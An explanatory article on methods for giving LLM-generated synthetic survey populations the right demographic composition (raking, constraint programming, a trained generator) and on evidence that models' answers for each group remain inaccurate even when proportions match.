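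Raking also can't fill an empty cell, because zero multiplied by any weight is zero. Suppose the model had written no men without jobs. The raked sample would still have 52 women and 57 employed people, but all 48 men would be employed and only 9 of the women would be. Both marginal distributions would match their targets exactly, yet the sample would have about a third as many employed women as the real population. For the same reason, raking could not restore the uninsured people missing from the health records that Anderson and colleagues generated with GPT-4.1.

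Researchers who have official counts for every combination of attributes can weight each cell directly, as Song and Hong did with the Korean personas. This also corrects the relationships between the weighted attributes, provided that no cell is empty. In either case, extreme weights are a useful warning. If one synthetic retired man has a weight of 8, everything the model invented about him counts eight times. Song and Hong note that Korea's standards for election polls allow weighting ratios between 0.7 and 1.5.

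### Solving for the published totals

In *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling*, Petit and Pachot (2025) use constraint programming to build a population from published percentages, without individual records. In constraint programming, a researcher lists the conditions a solution must meet, and a program called a solver searches for one.

The first step is to convert the percentages to whole numbers of people. For 20 householders, the RECS employment shares come to 9.4 full-time workers, 1.7 part-time workers, 2.3 people not employed and 6.5 retired people. Rounding down gives 9, 1, 2 and 6, which leaves two people to assign. They go to the part-time and retired categories, which have the largest remainders, so the targets become 9, 2, 2 and 7.

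The researcher then adds rules for individuals, for example that nobody under 19 is retired. The solver fills in a small batch of people who obey all the rules, while minimizing the total gap for each attribute,

Σ |*c*(*j*) − *t*(*j*)|

where *c*(*j*) is the number of people the solver puts in category *j* and *t*(*j*) is the number still needed. It subtracts the finished batch from the targets and moves on to the next. A language model comes in only afterwards, to answer questions in the role of each person.

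A solver is exact only for the totals that the researcher supplies. In the population of 100 adults, a solver given only the totals for sex and employment could return anywhere from 9 to 52 employed women, all with zero error. Petit and Pachot handle this by treating a pair of attributes, such as age and employment, as a single attribute with its own targets, which requires a published cross-tabulation. Without one, they use a subject-specific rule or assume independence, and they say that researchers must state the assumption.

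In a simulated election among 100,000 people, matching the marginal distributions of both age and location removed almost all of the error in the vote shares. But age and location were unrelated in the simulation, and each person's chance of voting for a candidate was the average of one figure for their age and one for their location. The result therefore depended only on the marginal distributions, so the example could not have shown any harm from a wrong joint distribution.

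A test on the French district of Mulhouse used five attributes and three cross-tabulations. The solver matched everything except age, which had an average error of 4.9 percent. Petit and Pachot attribute this error to age having the most constraints, but that is probably not the full explanation. Two of the cross-tabulations, age by area and age by employment, include age, and the solver matched both exactly. Matching either one fixes the number of people in each age group, so the separate list of ages must have disagreed with them. Petit and Pachot mention that the method could also be used to detect such inconsistencies in official statistics.

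Computing time is modest for small populations. Generating 5,000 people with 15 attributes each took nearly three hours on an Apple M2 Pro computer, at about 20 seconds per batch of ten. The authors' company, Emotia, runs a virtual polling service based on the method. The authors compared the method's output only with its own targets, not with the output of other methods.

### Training a generator with a penalty

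*SemaPop* (Qin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a smaller generator trained on individual records. The language model, Qwen3-8B, writes a short description of each person in the training data and converts it to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The generator turns an embedding and some random noise into a complete record. During training, a second network scores how realistic the records look, and the generator adjusts to improve its scores.

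Realistic individuals can still add up to the wrong population, so the generator also pays a penalty for wrong proportions. It minimizes

loss = realism loss + 0.4 × marginal error

where the marginal error is the average gap between the generated and real distributions of each attribute. This is a soft constraint. The generator can accept slightly wrong proportions if that makes the records look more realistic.

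Qin and colleagues trained it on 50,873 records with 23 attributes and compared the output with about two million other records. All the records came from an existing synthetic population of Sweden, so the test measures how well the method reproduces that dataset, not how well it represents real Swedes. "Valid combinations" below means the share of generated people whose full set of attributes also occurs in the reference population.

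| Version | Marginal error | Error for pairs of attributes | Valid combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard generator, no descriptions or penalty | 0.0111 | 0.0607 | 52.0 |
| SemaPop, no descriptions | 0.0106 | 0.0572 | 60.5 |
| SemaPop, descriptions unrelated to the person | 0.0112 | 0.0613 | 45.9 |
| SemaPop, descriptions that state exact attributes | 0.0137 | 0.0704 | 78.2 |
| SemaPop, looser descriptions | 0.0104 | 0.0554 | 74.0 |

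The descriptions helped mainly by reducing the number of implausible people, and only when they described the right person. Stating the exact attributes produced the most valid combinations but also the largest errors in the proportions. Qin and colleagues chose a version with looser descriptions, but about a quarter of the people it generated still had combinations of attributes that never occur in the reference population.

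They also raked the finished populations. As they ran more rounds, the marginal and pairwise errors stayed stable with the penalty but grew without it. So it helps to generate a population close to the target proportions, even if a researcher plans to correct it afterwards.

Editing the descriptions was an unreliable way to change the population. Removing mentions of public transport from frequent users' descriptions cut their average by about 1.5 trips a day, but adding them to infrequent users' descriptions had almost no effect. Shifting the embeddings directly did increase the infrequent users' trips, so the generator could produce the change but didn't respond to the added text.

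SemaPop is the most demanding of these methods. Each description took about four seconds to write, so writing them one at a time for all 71,135 training and validation records would take about 79 hours. The researchers used a workstation with four high-end graphics processors. SemaPop also needs tens of thousands of individual records, which a county planner with only published totals doesn't have.

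### How the methods compare with a prompt

| Method | Data needed | Match to known proportions | Source of the links between attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-enhanced prompt | Marginal distributions | Approximate, sometimes poor | The model |
| Attributes drawn by code | Marginals, cross-tabulations or records | Exact, or within sampling noise | The official data, or none if only marginals are available |
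| Model's probabilities, rows drawn by code | None, but real shares help | As good as the estimates | The model, in a form that people can read |
| Raking | Marginals and a generated table | Exact, unless needed records are missing | The model |
| Constraint programming | Percentages and rules | Exact, if the inputs agree | Cross-tabulations and rules |
| SemaPop | Individual records | Approximate | The records |

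No published study appears to have tested any of these methods against context-enhanced generation on the same survey. Sun and colleagues compared random silicon sampling with real respondents' profiles, Sidorenko compared three ways of prompting without proportions, and Qin and colleagues compared SemaPop with other trained generators. The studies of raking compared populations before and after raking.

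We can therefore only infer that code matches known proportions better than a model does, but the inference is safe. When Zhao, Du and Wang supplied census shares and requested one person at a time, all six models missed the racial and ethnic shares by much more than random draws would have. Requesting people in batches would probably narrow the gap, but it could not match the shares more closely than fixed quotas do.

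The better method for getting the joint distribution depends on what data the researcher has. Drawing from real records or a full cross-tabulation should be better than relying on the model to combine attributes. If only marginals are available, code has to assume the attributes are independent, and a model could do better or worse than that. Raking a model's table makes sense when the researcher has some evidence that the associations in it are about right.

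Proportions imposed outside the model are also easier to check, because anyone can rerun a sampling program or recalculate a set of weights. If a prompt supplies the proportions instead, the researcher has to count how often each attribute appears in the finished table, and a different model or wording may give different proportions.

The cost depends mainly on how much the model still has to write. Raking takes seconds and needs no further requests. Drawing attributes for 2,000 households in code and asking the model about each one separately would take 2,000 requests, compared with 100 in batches of 20. But Sun and colleagues' bill of $0.70 suggests that short answers need not be expensive.

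### The case for putting proportions in the prompt

Putting the proportions in a prompt requires no separate program, and someone who has never raked a survey can write the prompt in a few minutes. This advantage is shrinking, because models with access to a computer can write and run the sampling program themselves. GPT-4o probably did so for the surgery patients in Seoul. A researcher who asks for the program along with the table can easily check the composition.

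The better argument for giving the model the proportions is that they can inform it about the target attributes. A 40-year-old in a town where half the adults are retired may live in a different kind of home from a 40-year-old in a college town. If a program draws each person's attributes and gives them to the model one person at a time, the model has no information about which kind of town it is. Likewise, information about some of a population's opinions may help a model estimate others. Weights applied after generation can't supply this information either.

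Researchers can do both by having a program assign each person's attributes and also listing the proportions for the whole population in each person's prompt. Running this with and without the list would be a useful experiment. The composition P(*B*) would be identical in both versions, so any consistent change in the answers would have to come from P(*V* | *B*), the model's estimate of how people with a given background answer.

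## If the proportions match, are the survey answers representative too?

A synthetic population can contain exactly the right mix of people and still give the wrong answers. The earlier formula for P(*V*), the share of people giving an answer, is a weighted average over groups:

share giving the answer = Σ (group's share of the population) × (share of that group giving the answer)

Quotas, raking and proportions in a prompt are all meant to adjust the first factor. The second comes from the model, and proportions in a prompt might influence it a little but don't guarantee that it is right.

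Write *w* for a group's real share of the population and *p* for the real share of the group that gives the answer. If *w*′ and *p*′ are the same figures in the generated table, then

generated total − real total = Σ (*w*′ − *w*) × *p*′ + Σ *w* × (*p*′ − *p*)

The first sum is the error from composition, and the second is the error from the answers. Giving every group its real share removes the first error but not the second.

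For example, two models could each generate a population with exactly the age shares of the invented town used earlier to compare distance measures and answer a question about a new bus line.

| | Share of adults | Real support | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 30% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 40–64 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Whole town | 100% | 51% | 61% | 51% |

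The first model's total is ten points too high, and raking by age can't improve it because every age group already has the right share. The second model's total is correct only because it overstates support among the young and understates it among the old, and the errors cancel out. Its gap in support between the youngest and oldest groups is 45 points, compared with 20 in reality.

Composition errors and answer errors can also cancel each other. Suppose a third model's support figures are 2 points too low in every age group, but 40 percent of the people it generates are young and only 10 percent are old. Its total is again 51 percent, the correct figure. Correcting the ages lowers the total to 49 percent, so the estimate gets worse even though the population is more accurate. This kind of cancellation could explain the few scores that fell in LLM-S³ when the prompt included proportions.

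### Tests that start from real people

Researchers can isolate the answer error with silicon sampling, which takes the composition from real respondents. Some call the simulated respondents "digital twins".

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. It found that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

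The polling firm Verasight has published a series of similar tests. It sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when synthetic ones do badly, but it describes its methods in some detail. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), the firm surveyed 2,000 American adults and gave GPT-5.2 a written profile of each one, including race, education, income, party and 2024 vote. On 52 questions that allowed one answer, the share choosing each option was off by 14.5 percentage points on average, though the errors varied widely between questions.

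| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable | 2.5 |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 |
| Who is responsible for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 |
| How customer service is changing | 27 |
| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 |
| Whether employers respect online degrees | 33 |

Every row used the same 2,000 profiles, so composition can't explain the differences. Morris and Leff point out that the best results were on polarized political questions, where party largely predicts the answer. Little in a profile would predict whether someone once had bad medical care. Song and Hong cite a Korean study by Kim and Nah that found a similar pattern. Its simulated interviews partly reproduced people's opinions but not their personal experiences.

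The results for questions that allowed several answers were so poor that Morris and Leff left them out of these averages. GPT-5.2 never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of the real respondents selected.

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) found errors of about the same size, averaging 14 to 19 points, when it compared simulated answers with a real survey of media use. With Gemini, the error varied by nearly 50 points from one group to another, partly because the survey's teenagers were 10 to 19 years old and the synthetic ones were all 19. Song and Hong's limit of 1.81 points for another set of Korean personas holds only if the people in each group answer correctly, which is a lot to assume given errors this large.

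Matching group proportions is worthwhile only if the model's answers for each group are accurate enough. At a minimum, they should be more accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, applied this test to three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the overall average. They were worst for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Likewise, none of the models that Plečko and colleagues tested did meaningfully better than the correct national rate.

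If a researcher gave every group the same answer, composition would make no difference to the total at all. So a model that does worse than this on groups gives supplied proportions very little to work with. (A researcher who needs a synthetic survey usually doesn't have the real average, of course, so this comparison measures how much the models know about groups. It isn't an alternative method.)

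### Do models exaggerate group differences or flatten them?

The evidence is mixed. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models' answers with real answers to the General Social Survey and to the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. The models reproduced the overall distributions of answers reasonably well, but their answers depended far more on people's backgrounds than real answers do. For example, political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers.

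Suppose a population is half liberal and half conservative, and its answers to a yes-or-no question are evenly split overall. If politics explains 1.5 percent of the variation in answers, the two groups are about 12 points apart, with 44 percent of one and 56 percent of the other answering yes. If it explains 67 percent, they are about 82 points apart, at 9 and 91 percent.

Both versions give a national total of 50 percent, so the exaggeration doesn't show in the total. In a county that is 70 percent conservative, the real total would be 52 percent and the model's would be 66 percent, even if the synthetic population matched every proportion in the county. A model that has passed a national test could therefore still give a county planner the wrong total.

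Chen and colleagues also looked at decisions that depend on which group most favors something. The models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases. The larger models exaggerated the gaps at least as much as the smallest one did.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models kept the differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* also found that a system called THESEUS shrank differences between groups by pulling every group's answers toward an even split. As a result, its error was 6.6 points overall but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

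Errors like these largely cancel out in the total. Suppose 10 percent of Democrats and 85 percent of Republicans approve of a president, but the model gives 24 and 73 percent. It is 14 points too high for Democrats and 12 too low for Republicans, so with equal numbers of each party the total is only 1 point off. Simulating more people doesn't help much either. When Verasight went from 500 simulated people to 5,000, the overall error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

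Ratto's results suggest that the disagreement is partly due to topic, since the same models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. The form of the answer probably matters too. As with the coin flips, a model that has to choose one option can make a group that splits 60 to 40 look unanimous, while stated probabilities can stay closer to the middle. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), whose authors have a commercial interest in synthetic panels, reports that measured accuracy changes sharply with the form of the answer. But Chen and colleagues used both forms, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

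In older studies, simulated answers also matched real ones well overall but poorly in detail. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real votes in Argyle and colleagues' experiments was 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but about 0.02 for political independents in 2020. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo play different Americans and rate social and political groups. In 48 percent of cases, the statistical relationship between a person's background and their ratings differed significantly from the real one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign.

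### Asking for the total directly

In a finished table, the total always equals the weighted sum of the groups, because a researcher calculates both from the same rows. If the researcher skips the table and asks a model what "the average person" thinks, the answer may not match the weighted sum of the model's answers for each group.

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) turned this into a test that needs hardly any human data. They had models rate how harmful various claims were, on a six-point scale, as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men average 2 and women average 4, the population can't average 5. For each combination of model, topic and prompt, they measured the share of claims for which the average person's rating fell between the man's and the woman's. Only 12 of the 96 combinations could plausibly meet a standard of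 80 percent.

A stricter test was whether one fixed mix of men and women, such as 50 to 50, could account for all the averages on a topic. It could in 19 of the 96 combinations. In the other 77, the answers did not reflect a stable population whose composition anyone could correct.

The test is a little harsh, because a prompt about an average person may change the implied age or education as well as the sex. Still, telling a model that 54 percent of the population are women won't make its overall figure consistent with its figures for women and men. It is safer to generate answers for each group and average them in code.

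### When the model writes the rest of the profile

Real profiles are scarce, so researchers often start with a few census attributes and have a model add the rest. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li and colleagues measured what these additions do to the answers. They drew 1,000 people per state from census data on the joint distribution of attributes such as age, sex and race, then created four versions of each population:

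- the census attributes alone, with nothing written by a model;
- the same people with model-written facts, such as income, education and occupation;
- the same people with subjective details added, such as political views and leisure interests;
- the census attributes with a free-form life story.

A model then voted as each person. With Llama 3.1 70B in both roles, the bare census profiles gave the most realistic map of the 2024 election. Each further layer moved the results to the left, until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted in the same direction, even though the real results were presumably in the training data. In tests with six open models, the drift also persisted when one model wrote the profiles and another voted. Instructions to be neutral made no substantial difference.

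Age, sex, race and state came from the census in every version, so all four versions would have passed a check of those attributes. But the added details are also part of a population's composition. If a model makes most of its invented people liberal, the mix of ideologies is wrong, and the votes reflect that. So some of the drift is probably composition error in attributes that nobody supplied. Supplying the real shares of party and ideology might reduce it, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

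The same thing seemed to happen on less political subjects. As the profiles got longer, the simulated people became more likely to prefer an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one. These questions had no real answers to compare with, so it isn't certain that the longer profiles made the simulated answers less accurate.

### Stable results that don't match people

Jahn, Klinke and colleagues tested how far researchers without real answers can trust a simulation that gives the same result when it is run again. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary on their research group's blog, describes a survey about plant-based meat that they repeated in three weekly waves. They collected three samples of real people through Prolific, an online panel, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study covered 123 variables and 11,648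 observations.

They compared three ways of generating the respondents. The consistency score is the average pass rate in checks of whether the waves agreed.

| Source of respondents | Consistency across waves |
|---|---|
| One prompt for a whole batch | 0.59 |
| Respondents built up one after another | 0.75 |
| Diverse personas first, then expanded into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

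The most elaborate method was almost as consistent as real people. But the average agreement between synthetic and real respondents stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from wave to wave, but opinions of the products and relationships between variables were less stable.

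This is the survey version of a fixed bias, which repetition can't reveal. The study doesn't separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of the wrong mix of respondents, though. Its real respondents also came from an online panel, Prolific, so a synthetic population that resembled the whole country could have scored lower because it didn't resemble Prolific's users.

### Where the answers come close

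Some studies find much better agreement. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, gave models the profiles of 1,482 people from a face-to-face survey in Chile. On questions about trust in institutions such as the police and the press, the best results had an accuracy above 0.90. So did their F1 scores, which combine how many of the predicted answers are correct with how many of the real answers the model found. (Two consulting organizations funded the work.)

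Results varied widely between questions, and the models did worse on the state of the economy. High accuracy is also easier to reach when most people give similar answers. If 90 percent of people distrust political parties, a model that always predicts distrust is right 90 percent of the time without using any information about individuals. González-Bustamante and colleagues call for further tests of whether the distributions match.

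Synthetic surveys have also come close to real polls on standard political questions. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. The familiar questions are also the ones whose earlier poll results could have been in a model's training data.

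Forecasting an election that hasn't happened yet removes that advantage. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes the firm's forecasts for 14 races, which it finalized five weeks before the vote. The firm adjusted a table of 21 million attribute combinations to match the 2024 results and current party identification figures, then drew 1,000 synthetic people per state from it. GPT-6 Sol then estimated each person's probability of voting for each candidate.

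| | Synthetic forecast | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did slightly better than the synthetic forecast. After subtracting each one's average lean, the typical error was about 5.1 points for the polls and 6.0 for the forecast. With only 14 races, that difference could easily be due to chance. The forecast also got the direction of most group differences right, but understated their size.

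It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. The makeup of the synthetic sample may have contributed to the overall error, since adjusting to the 2024 results doesn't show who will vote in a midterm. I think this is a respectable result for a method that interviewed nobody, although Verasight presents it as a failure.

### Correcting the answers with a few real people

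Raking corrects composition using official totals. Correcting the answers takes real answers, but perhaps not many. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a method that uses 100 of them. The model answers for everyone, including those 100 people, and the gap between their real and simulated answers serves to correct the total:

estimate = λ × (average simulated answer) + average over the 100 people of (real answer − λ × simulated answer)

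The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the model. Suppose the first model simulates 61 percent support for the bus line across the invented town and 62 percent among the 100 real people. Of those 100 people, 52 percent actually support it. With λ = 1, the estimate is 61 + (52 − 62) = 51 percent. With λ = 0, it is 52 percent, the same as an ordinary poll of the 100 people.

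Krsteski and colleagues tried this on daily calorie intake and two opinion questions. They produced the simulated answers in four ways, using three small open models and GPT-4o mini. Without correction, the averages were off by 35 to 86 percent of the true value, depending on the method. These errors were larger than those of a crude baseline that used random answers for the opinion questions and the previous day's food diary for calories. With the best choice of λ, the error fell to between 3 and 5 percent.

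The estimates are accurate mostly because of the 100 real respondents. The best values of λ were about 0.15 for calories and 0.3 and 0.05 for the opinion questions, so the model's answers had little influence on the estimates. A plain average of the 100 real answers would also have had no systematic error. The model made the estimates more precise, but the largest gain on any question was 14 percent, equivalent to having 114 real respondents. Averaged over the three questions, the gains were between 1 and 7 percent. Fixing λ at 1 made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone, reducing precision as much as losing 32 to 43 of the 100 people would.

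The formula shows what a larger gain would take. If the simulated sample is very large and *r* is the correlation between individual simulated and real answers, then

gain in precision = 1 / (1 − *r*²) − 1

A gain of 14 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Making 100 people as informative as 200 would require a correlation of about 0.71. Newer models might come closer, but Chen and colleagues found that none of the models they tested predicted individuals better than the strongest simple statistical baseline built from real survey data.

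A correction for the whole population can also increase the error for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to calorie intake, the error fell for six of the seven groups they checked but rose for women, from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. For men, it fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent.

Correct composition still matters with this method, because the simulated answers have to be averaged over people who resemble the real population. Krsteski and colleagues had the actual profiles of the other respondents, but a researcher with only published totals would have to build that population first. The 100 real people would also have to be representative.

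### When is composition the main problem?

With two groups, the error caused by wrong proportions equals the error in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups' answers. If a table has 75 percent women instead of 50 and the sexes differ by 4 points, the overall result is off by 1 point. If the share of Republicans is 10 points too high and the parties differ by 80 points, the result is off by 8.

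With more groups, the composition error is at most the total variation distance times the largest gap between groups. In the census test, GPT-4o's racial mix had a total variation distance of 0.39 from the target. That could shift the total by up to 2 points on a question where racial groups differ by at most 5 points, and by up to 16 points where they differ by as much as 40.

So supplying proportions should help most when the model would otherwise get an attribute's proportions badly wrong, people's answers differ strongly by that attribute, and the model can roughly reproduce how each group answers. Answers to many political questions differ strongly by party and ideology, but often not by sex, age or region, the attributes for which official figures are easiest to find. Song and Hong cite a 2014 simulation of Korean election polls by Jang and colleagues, in which weighting by those three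 attributes barely reduced the systematic error.

How much wrong proportions shift the total depends on the gap between groups in the model's answers, not the real gap. In the example about liberals and conservatives, having 10 points too many conservatives would shift the total by 1.2 points if the answers were realistic and by 8.2 points if the model exaggerated the gap as much as described. Correct proportions are therefore especially valuable with a model that stereotypes, although they don't remove the stereotypes. They hardly matter with a model that flattens every difference.

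The health records that Anderson and colleagues generated for Mississippi with GPT-4.1 probably had a seriously skewed mix of people. Raking brought the records much closer to the real survey, but even a perfect match on the five raked attributes would explain only about half of the improvement. The rest came from attributes such as health and behavior, which had no raking targets. In Colorado, where the generated incomes were much closer to the real ones to begin with, raking brought almost no improvement.

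A researcher can test which factor matters most with a question that real people have already answered. Pairing each set of shares, real and generated, with each set of answers, real and generated, gives four totals, shown below for the third model of the invented town.

| | Real answers | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real age shares | 51% | 49% |
| Generated age shares | 53% | 51% |

The wrong ages add 2 points and the wrong answers subtract 2, so the errors cancel out. *Necessary for What?* recommends that survey organizations audit models on questions they have already asked. However, an audit only covers the questions it includes, and a model's error can vary widely between questions. For the same 2,000 people, GPT-5.2's error was 2.5 points on one question and 33 on another.
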